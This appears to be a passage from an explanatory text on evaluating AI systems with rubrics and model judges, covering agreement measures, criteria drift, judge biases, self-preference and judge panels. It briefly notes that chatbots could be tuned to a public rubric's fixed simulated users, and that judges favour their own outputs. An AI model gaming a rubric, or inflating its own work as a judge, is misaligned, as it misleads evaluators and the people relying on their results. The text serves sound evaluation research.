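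The measure of agreement is *macro F1*. For the verdict "met", F1 is twice the number of correct "met" verdicts, divided by that doubled number plus the number of wrong "met" verdicts and the number of missed ones. Macro F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met". The averaging matters because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A grader that marked every criterion as met would therefore be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44. Random verdicts in the same proportion would get 0.50, and GPT-4.1 got 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries, reran the grader on 3,000 of the replies and got 0.707, so the figure is at least reproducible.

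The score of 0.709 is well short of 1, but physicians agree with one another only about as well. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians' verdicts also cover only 34 criteria that recur across conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* reused the rubrics for 3,474 answers, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria each applied to only one conversation. The 0.709 may not hold for those criteria, since the physicians' verdicts don't cover them.

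Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why physicians disagree. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, the choice of criterion for 15.8%, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8%. Criteria with more evaluative wording led to more disagreement, but wording and text length together explained only about 1% of it. Conversations with missing context or ambiguous phrasing had 2.55 times the odds of a split, whereas true medical uncertainty made no difference. Once criteria are fairly specific, evaluators may therefore gain more by adding missing context to the cases than by refining the rubric, though even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

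*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning research from scratch, using 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. For each paper, two engineers drafted a rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors corrected it, which took several weeks in all. The rubric is a tree. Its top item is the claim that the agent has replicated the paper, the next level lists the main contributions, and the branches divide until an expert could check each item in under 15 minutes. Each of these items passes or fails, and weighted averages up the tree combine the results into a single score. The agents never see the rubric, and two further papers serve as a development set.

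Experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so OpenAI's o3-mini does it for about $66. To test the model, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared their verdicts with the model's. Its F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. It scored highest when judging whether results matched the paper (0.94) and lowest when judging whether code was correct just from reading it (0.72), which again suggests that judging is easier when something has run. They treated the human grades as correct, so the test doesn't measure how closely two experts would have agreed. They also acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid, so a score of 40% depends partly on how they divided and weighted the work.

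*VERA-MH* splits its rubric further. Its model judges at first received the whole rubric at once and returned ratings that nobody could trace to a reason. The judge now answers up to 35 narrow questions one at a time, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious failures. This change made clinicians agree more with each other and with the model judges. It also makes it possible to see which behaviour lowered a chatbot's rating, although the judge skips the remaining questions on a topic after the first failure and so may miss others.

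The agreement of 0.77 between clinicians comes from *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Three clinicians rated each conversation, without knowing which chatbot it came from, and all three agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings. The 0.77 is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters. The model judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict was slightly higher, at 0.81, but this does not show that it is better than a clinician, because a majority of three cancels out individual mistakes.

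All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric. They trained together and got feedback after every 30 conversations, so clinicians who used the rubric without that preparation might agree less. Bentley and colleagues also tested an earlier version, with a 30-item form and ten simulated users, so their agreement figure may not hold for the current version, which has 100 simulated users.

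### Criteria drift

People often discover what they care about only by reading outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this *criteria drift*. The study observed nine practitioners using a tool for building automatic checks. A model had extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Participants marked its outputs as good or bad while the tool looked for checks that matched their marks.

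Some participants in Shankar and colleagues' study added criteria when they saw unforeseen kinds of bad output, and some reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Others had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had only "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging outputs. A rubric fixed early may therefore give very consistent scores for something its writers would no longer choose to measure.

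The study is small, and its participants spent at most 40 minutes on a task that was mostly not their own, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the drift. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have ended the drift, because the criteria were adapting to the outputs. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they meet common mistakes. I find this persuasive for new faults, because no one can list them in advance. The move from "all" to "most" is more worrying. The participants might have sensibly corrected an over-strict rule, or they might have lowered the standard to what the model could do. They would have had trouble telling which they had done.

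Development examples are the best solution because they let people learn from outputs before scoring starts. One participant said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Development examples have to come from systems like the ones under test, since a new model can fail in ways that old patches never did.

For faults that appear only during scoring, the company can number its rubrics and report both versions. Suppose that agent A passes on 72 of 100 bugs under version 1, and B on 68. While reading, a maintainer notices that some patches write customers' card numbers to a log file. This is a serious fault and nobody had thought to include it. The company adds an item and rescores every patch:

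| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, fixed before scoring | 72 | 68 |
| Version 2, which also forbids card numbers in the log | 61 | 66 |

Version 2 is surely the better rubric. But the maintainer found this fault by reading these patches, and an equally close look might have turned up a fault more common in B's. The company should publish both rows, explain what changed and why, and then compare the agents on new bugs, keeping version 2 unchanged. Rescoring takes little work when tests or a model apply the rubric, and much more when people do.

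Spring Health described a first version of VERA-MH in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), took public comments for 60 days and revised it. It expects to keep revising it as clinical opinion changes. The rubric can still be frozen for a single comparison, as long as all the chatbots being compared are scored under the same version.

### Agreement on an incomplete rubric

Narrow items and fixed wording make raters more consistent, but the raters may all miss the same problem. In the web shop, two maintainers could agree on every item of version 1 and still approve a patch that leaks card numbers. The clinicians who rated the VERA-MH conversations had mixed opinions about how realistic the simulated users were, and agreement about the chatbots' replies can't show whether real people in a crisis would write like those users.

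Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave several model judges identical criteria, fixed in advance, for work that people had already rated. On all seven sets of work rated on graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. For essays by language learners, agreement averaged 0.38 among one group of four judges and 0.18 between those judges and the human raters, on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. Part of the gap may be due to the instructions, since the people worked from each benchmark's original version and the judges from a rewritten one.

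Whether a rubric is right can also depend on where it is used. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, has a category for answers that fail because they do not fit local guidelines, regulations or access to care. Physicians from a single country might all agree on a rubric that would mark good advice as wrong in another country.

Publishing a rubric creates a different risk, because developers can train against it. Rao and Callison-Burch note that developers already use rubric scores as training rewards. *VERA-MH* generates new conversations for every run, so memorising them would not help, but its 100 simulated users are public and fixed, and a developer could tune a chatbot to them. A chatbot trained this way might learn to give a crisis number whenever the rubric rewards it and still handle a situation the rubric doesn't cover badly.

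Keeping everything secret doesn't work well either, because an agent that doesn't know what the task requires can fail unfairly. This happened when SWE-bench's tests required function names that the problem descriptions never mentioned. PaperBench has a workable compromise. It gives agents the paper and a list of clarifications from the paper's author, including which parts are out of scope, but not the rubric items or their weights. Starace and colleagues also withhold some papers for internal use, so they can check whether a high score on the public papers carries over to papers that no developer has seen.

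## One model judging another: the procedure and its known biases

HealthBench, PaperBench and VERA-MH use a language model to score outputs, because having experts read so many would be too expensive. The evaluator writes a prompt that contains the task, the output and instructions for scoring it, and a program extracts the verdict from the judge's reply. For the web shop, the prompt might contain the bug report, the agent's patch, the rubric item about declined cards, and an instruction to answer "pass" or "fail" with a sentence of explanation.

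The evaluator can ask the judge to pick the better of two outputs, score a single output, or decide whether an output meets each item of a rubric. Comparing pairs can reveal small differences, but not whether either output is any good. The prompt can include a *reference answer*, such as a maintainer's fix for the same bug. Without one, the judge has to work out what a correct patch would do, and some evaluators instruct it to write its own answer before it examines the candidates. The judge may see only the final patch or the agent's whole transcript, and it may have tools for running code or looking up sources.

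Some replies from judge models contain no usable verdict. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges refused to score some material, mainly on criminal law. Evaluators should report how many such cases occurred and how they handled them, because dropping them removes a particular kind of task from the results.

### The case for model judges

Model judges are cheap. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two models score 2,000 answers on five aspects of quality for $77.81, or about four cents an answer. They estimate that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. A model judge also doesn't get tired, and it gets the same instructions for every output. If the company adds a rubric item halfway through, it can rescore every earlier patch the same day.

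*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that the verdicts are also good enough. It compares model judges' verdicts with the preferences of 58 experts on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, and of thousands of users of a public comparison site. Strong judges such as GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Supporters conclude that anyone who would accept one expert's preference should accept the model's too.

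That figure is raw agreement. When every comparison has a winner, chance agreement is 50%, so 80% is only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Zheng and colleagues' result is also about preferences, so it is good evidence that a model can predict which of two chatbot answers people will like, but weaker evidence that it can tell whether a code patch charges a customer twice.

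### Position

A model judge that compares two outputs may favour the one shown first or the one shown second because of its position. The judge processes both as one long text, so their order can affect its verdict, probably most when they are close in quality.

Suppose agents A and B are equally good, and the company shows the judge 100 pairs of patches with A's always first. On 60 pairs the judge chooses by content, and each agent wins 30. On the other 40 it picks whichever patch comes second, so B wins by 70 to 30. If the company repeats the comparison with B's patches first, the 60 verdicts stay the same and the other 40 switch to A. Counting those 40 as ties gives each agent 30 wins.

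Judges differ greatly in how much the order of the options affects their verdicts. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared verdicts on pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. In 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in only one did it choose whichever came first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and leaned towards the second summary much less strongly.

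*Reliability without Validity* measures how far the first answer's share of wins departs from 50% when every pair is judged in both orders. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Frontier models and models that reason at length before answering generally showed less of this bias. A figure near zero doesn't prove that the verdicts are stable. A judge that wrongly favours the first answer on ten pairs and the second on ten others shows no overall bias but still gives 20 unreliable verdicts. Weaker judges' verdicts can be especially unstable on long outputs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* found that on one set of long outputs, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of pairs when the order was swapped.

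Running both orders doubles the number of judge calls per comparison, but it also shows how often the verdict changes with the order. Scoring outputs one at a time removes the effect of candidate order, but the order of the score options and criteria in the rubric can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a remedy that rotates the options so that each score appears equally often in each position. For a five-point scale this takes ten runs per item, which is a lot for a routine evaluation but could be worthwhile in a one-off check of a new judge.

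### Length and style

Model judges usually give longer answers better scores. Some of the extra length may be useful detail, but a judge can also give credit for detail without checking whether it is relevant or true, as a busy human reader might.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service, then rank all the answers. Among answers to the same question, doubling the length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher out of eight, after controlling for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, the improvement was between 1.7 and 3.0 places.

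These figures can't separate useful detail from padding. Ansari and colleagues describe a more direct test by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, who paired long medical answers with unrelated questions. Some judges still gave the answers high scores, so those scores must have reflected something other than whether the text answered the question.

The simplest remedy is to set the same length limit for every system. If this would distort the task, evaluators can check whether the ranking holds among answers of similar length. To reduce differences in style, they can have a separate model rewrite every output in one voice. This alters part of what the judge should assess, as with the comments in the web shop's patches, and the rewriting model may also change the content.

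### Self-preference on tasks with known answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of its model family, higher than their quality warrants. It is difficult to measure because the judge's own output may actually be the best, so how often a judge favors its own outputs is weak evidence of bias.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, get round this by using tasks that a program can check. One is IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The other is LiveCodeBench, the set of programming problems that ImpossibleBench also used. They turned each instruction and each hidden test into a rubric item, and asked 12 models whether outputs by all 12 met it. The program's verdict is the ground truth, so every false pass is identifiable. Their measure is

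self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own failures / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' failures

If a judge passes 12% of the items that its own outputs fail and 8% of those that other models' outputs fail, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Dividing by the rate for other models keeps a judge that is lenient to every model from looking biased toward its own outputs.

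On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most were only slightly above it, and only two were significantly so. On LiveCodeBench, eight were significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B 5.97 and GPT-5 20.15. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio of 20 means that GPT-5 wrongly passed at most 5% of other models' failures, so even a moderate false-pass rate on its own failures could produce that figure. Those mistakes still matter when an evaluator uses GPT-5 to compare its own outputs with those of other models.

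A strong model's failures may be harder to spot because its bad code is nearly right. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how often all 12 judges scored them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups. It fell to about 7 in the next group, and the easiest group had no GPT-5 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed above 1 in every group. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the effect for GPT-5.

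I doubt the rest is all favouritism. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes a program, it may misread the problem in the same way when it judges the program. Grouping outputs by how difficult 12 judges found them doesn't correct for a mistake that only one judge tends to make. The judge would then be repeating its own error rather than favouring its own work, which is the lack of independence that Li and Yin object to.

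One result suggests actual recognition. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open-weight judges which outputs they had written. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they identified as theirs and 0.72 for those they did not. But a judge might claim code because it already rates the code as correct. The scores are wrong in either case, but the remedies differ. Disguising the author could prevent recognition but would not stop a judge from repeating its own mistake when grading.

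Self-preference persisted even when the criteria were as clear as "no commas". It was considerably worse when judges compared pairs of outputs than when they scored outputs one at a time or by rubric. Longer reasoning did not reduce self-preference on IFEval, although it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more accurate. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

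Pombal and colleagues also examined HealthBench, which has no ground truth, so they used the majority verdict of five judges instead. Relative to that verdict, and after allowing for its general leniency, GPT-5 inflated its own score by more than four points out of 100, which could easily change the order of the leading models. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, inflated its own by nearly 11, while Meta's Llama models showed no self-preference. The bias was stronger for items about communication and emergency referrals than for items about accuracy.

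### Self-preference without an answer key

When there is no answer key, researchers can measure a model's bias toward its own answers by comparing its rankings with other models' rankings of the same answers. Ansari and colleagues did this with the 620 medical questions. Each of the eight models ranked all eight answers, which were shown in random order with the models' names removed. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others put an answer fifth on average and its own model puts it second, the bias is three places. The answer's quality can't explain the difference, because all eight models ranked the same text.

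All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The ranks below follow from the win rates and biases that Ansari and colleagues report.

| Model | Average rank from the other judges | Average rank from itself | Bias in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
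| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

A count of wins would have been misleading for several of these models. The two Qwen models seldom ranked their own answers above a competitor's, but they still placed them higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked it first overall. Its bias of 0.97 may still be an underestimate, because the others gave it an average rank of 2.0 and it could have gained at most one place. Its figure therefore isn't comparable with Sol's.

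Raw scores can also hide a judge's preference for its own answers. Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competing answers, but it scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, because it scored all answers strictly.

The average of 1.22 is slightly too high as a measure of each judge's bias, because the other judges push an answer down when they move their own up. With eight candidates, this accounts for roughly an eighth of the figure. However, the seven other judges include a model from the same family, which may also favour the answer, which would lower the average.

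The bias hardly changed when judges ranked 100 of the questions without a rubric (1.26 places). It was smaller in the simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and showed no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

The main limitation is that physicians have not finished their own review of the answers, so the study shows how much the judges disagree, but not which of them is right. When Sol ranks its answer above Terra's and Terra does the reverse, at least one is wrong. Each model probably prefers its own answer because it writes the kind of answer it rates highly, which makes any comparison that relies on a single judge unfair.

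Yang and colleagues instead looked for pairs of answers of equal quality, where an unbiased judge would have no reason to prefer its own. Two models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Across 20 models, self-preference did not decrease with capability, and often increased. Asking judges to compare answers one aspect at a time, rather than overall, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

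The weak point is the claim that the pairs are equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, more than twice the permitted gap within a pair. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers, drawn from cases that were deliberately hard to separate, into groups of equal quality. Their groups agreed with the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. Many supposedly equal pairs may therefore contain a better answer, and a judge that picked its own answer because it was better would look biased.

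### A study in which the bias disappeared

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested model judges on material that the models had selected but not written. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one. The selections had no prose style to recognise, but each model made typical choices, and a simple classifier identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

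Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 4.88 for its own and 3.79 for the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted statistically for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

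Some judges may still have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down, which is compatible with the average of 0.003. A version of the analysis that let the bias differ between judges found large differences between them but no significant average effect.

The result probably differs from the medical study's because the material differs. A medical answer reflects its author's phrasing, level of detail and idea of good advice, and a judge from the same model may reward all of these. A list of borrowed sentences shows much less of them. Chae and colleagues' result is a good reason to distrust raw self-preference figures, but Ansari and colleagues also controlled for quality and still found the effect with 2026 models, so evaluators should assume that it exists for ordinary text.

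### Labels that name the author

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues tested the effect of labels alone. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had scored almost equally. They then showed the judge each selection under both labels, as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points out of seven, regardless of who had made the selection. For six of the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores above the unlabelled level and the "other" label lowered them.

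They repeated the experiment with research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Actual model names can have a different effect. When Ansari and colleagues told judges which model had written each medical answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, possibly because a model does not always identify itself by its product name, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Names also carry reputations, and Chae and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them.

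Hiding the author's name from the judge deals only with the bias that the name causes. The medical study found most of its bias while the names were hidden. Evaluators can also easily forget to hide the name when a model reviews and improves its own draft, because the prompt often says whose draft it is.

### Tasks the judge cannot solve

A judge that can't work out the right answer has to rely on how plausible each candidate looks, so it may pass a wrong answer that resembles a right one. Having the judge write its own solution first and compare the candidates with it helps little if that solution is wrong. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on difficult pairs of answers. A judge based on GPT-4o that used this method picked the right answer in only 56.57% of cases, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

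The best judges have improved greatly on this benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* reports kappas from 0.27 to 0.88 for its 21 judges. If each position holds the right answer equally often, the lowest and highest kappas correspond to accuracies of about 64% and 94%. But harder tasks replace the ones that models have mastered, and evaluators most want help with tasks at the edge of what models can do.

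Such errors can also look like self-preference. Chae and colleagues report that Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. A model tends to answer and judge badly when it finds a question hard, so its wrong verdicts cluster on questions where its own answer is poor. The best remedy is to give the judge a correct reference answer from an independent source, so that it doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

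### Checking rubric items for agents

Even narrow rubric items can be hard to judge when an agent's work is very long. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench to measure how accurately models check such items. It contains 2,458 cases, each with one output and one rubric item. Two groups of people labelled every case separately, agreed at a kappa of 0.81 and settled disagreements by rechecking the evidence. This took about 500 hours.

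Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of satisfied items the judge accepts and the share of unsatisfied items it rejects. As with HealthBench, ordinary accuracy would be misleadingly high for a judge that accepted everything. Such a judge would be right on the 83% of coding items that are satisfied, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. Output length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

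| | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges came within about a point of the human annotators, which is much stronger support for model judges than agreement on chatbot preferences. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the final labels come from their verdicts. If both groups made the same mistake, it was recorded as the correct answer. Peng and colleagues also removed ambiguous items, so both people and models could be less accurate on an unedited rubric.

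The judges erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, or by adding requirements that the rubric didn't contain. One item required an agent to read a file before editing it. The agent had just created the file and edited it without reading it. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the item, treating the contents as already known, although the rubric made no such exception.

Checking several items in one call saves money, but on the coding transcripts all six models tested lost accuracy with four or five items per call, often by more than ten points. Stricter wording in the prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt that improves one judge can make another worse.

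Peng and colleagues also ran the same judge several times on each item and took the majority verdict. On coding transcripts, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.3 points and Kimi K2.6's by 3.0. Gains on research reports were about a point or less. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes.

The arithmetic explains why. If a judge is right about an item 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But if it is right only 30% of the time, three votes reduce this to 22% and five to 16%. Repetition removes random errors and entrenches systematic ones. GPT-oss-120B usually gave the wrong verdict on about a fifth of the coding items, and with nine votes its overall score fell by 3.6 points. (The experiments with voting, prompts and several items per call used only a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding items, so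 differences of a point or two may be noise.)

### What improves a judge most

The most effective step is to let the judge run the code. Pombal and colleagues' judges had to predict whether code would pass a test, and they wrongly predicted a pass more often for their own code. Running the test would have shown whether the code passed. In the web shop example, a judge that can click the payment button twice in a copy of the shop can see what happens instead of inferring it from the patch.

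When an answer can't be checked by running it, giving the judge a reference answer helps, because comparing two answers is usually easier than solving the problem. PaperBench's grader was likewise much better at checking whether results matched the paper than at judging code by reading it. The prompt must say that other solutions are acceptable, or the judge may reject a good patch because it differs from the maintainer's, as SWE-bench's tests did.

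Swapping the order of the answers and hiding which model wrote each one take little effort, and evaluators seldom have a reason to skip either step. To limit the self-preference that remains, the judge should come from a different model family than the systems it compares. A company comparing agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have to use a weaker judge to do this. If it uses a judge from one of those three companies instead, it should at least repeat the scoring with a judge from another and publish both sets of results.

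None of these steps shows how accurate the judge is on the company's own patches. To measure that, people have to score a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. They also need to look for text that seems written to sway the judge, since it can distort the verdict. They should use the sample to calculate a separate error rate for each agent, because a judge that is 90% accurate overall may still be lenient towards one of them.

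This check can take hundreds of cases. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 20% of agent A's bad patches and 10% of agent B's. With 50 bad patches from each, the company would see about ten false passes for A and five for B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need about 200 from each to be reasonably sure the difference was real. It would also have to repeat the check after changing the judge, the prompt or the kind of task, because a judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another, according to *Reliability without Validity*.

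## Panels of model judges and what their agreement shows

Running the same judge several times removes only its random errors, so an evaluator may prefer to ask several different models and take the majority verdict. If the models make different mistakes, the others will outvote whichever one is wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that when voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a larger group reaches the right verdict more often, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the appeal of panels to this theorem and tests whether model judges meet its conditions.

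Suppose three judges each decide correctly on 80% of the web shop's patches. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err on the same patches, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. If they act as a single judge on half of the patches and vote independently on the other half, the majority is right 84.8% of the time, halfway between the two.

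| Errors of the three judges | Majority is right | Verdict is unanimous | Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 52% | 1.5% |
| Half shared, half independent | 84.8% | 76% | 13.7% |
| Always the same | 80% | 100% | 20% |

As the judges become more alike, they agree more often, and their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right. An evaluator who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether frequent agreement comes from accurate judges or from judges that make the same mistakes.

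### The effective number of judges

A formula from survey statistics expresses this loss as a number of votes. If n judges have errors with correlation r, they count as

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Here r is the correlation between two judges' errors, with a wrong verdict coded as 1 and a right one as 0. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. In the half-shared example r is 0.5, so the three judges count as 1.5. Five judges at the same correlation count as about 1.7, and no number of them can count as more than 1/r, which is 2.

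The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance by n, while averaging correlated ones divides it only by the effective number. The derivation assumes that all judges have equal weight, that their errors vary equally, and that every pair has about the same correlation. A panel of four near-identical models and one very different one violates the last assumption. The value of r is also specific to a set of items and can change with the task.

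The effective number doesn't determine how accurate the majority is, and a panel can do worse than any of its members. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with r = 0.5 for every pair, can reach a majority accuracy anywhere from 72% to 88%. Accuracy is 72% if all three are wrong on 4% of the patches and exactly two are wrong on another 24%. Each judge still errs on only 20%, but usually when exactly one other judge is also wrong, and together they outvote the judge that is right.

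### Three small judges against GPT-4

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues made the best-known case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They compared a panel of three small models from different companies (Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then the usual judge. In one set of experiments, the judges received a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The table shows each judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, on three sets of questions.

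| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost between a seventh and an eighth as much. Voting explains little of that lead, because the small models individually beat GPT-4 in eight of the nine comparisons. The panel scored 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its own best member on two sets and 0.006 lower on the third. GPT-4's weakness was partly due to its prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was bringing in outside knowledge when it only had to compare two answers, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

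The panel's ranking of chatbots correlated more closely with the ranking derived from users' votes (0.917) than did GPT-4's (0.817) or that of the best single member (0.883). Its errors were also more consistent across the tested models, which matters in a comparison because a judge that overrates every system equally leaves their order unchanged. On a harder version of HotpotQA, the gap between the judge's score and the human score had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points across models for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

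Verga and colleagues did not test panels on mathematics or reasoning, determine how to choose a panel's members, or measure how much the three models' errors overlapped.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

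The random baseline is probably too low. Question writers often include a wrong option meant to tempt people who half understand the subject, and two quite different models could both choose it. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share an error. Neither effect makes the overlap harmless, because a panel whose models choose the same tempting option will still return the wrong answer.

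Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But accurate models also had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differed, so an evaluator who picks each company's best model for a panel may be choosing the models that err most alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Similarity rose with capability even though they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Their measure of similarity resembles kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies.

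Shared errors also distort judges' scores. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and marked other models' answers against its own. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it gave no credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges, working without an answer key, mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. Leaving a judge out of the ranking it produces therefore doesn't make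 that ranking fair. The study can't show that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

### Nine judges and 32 judges

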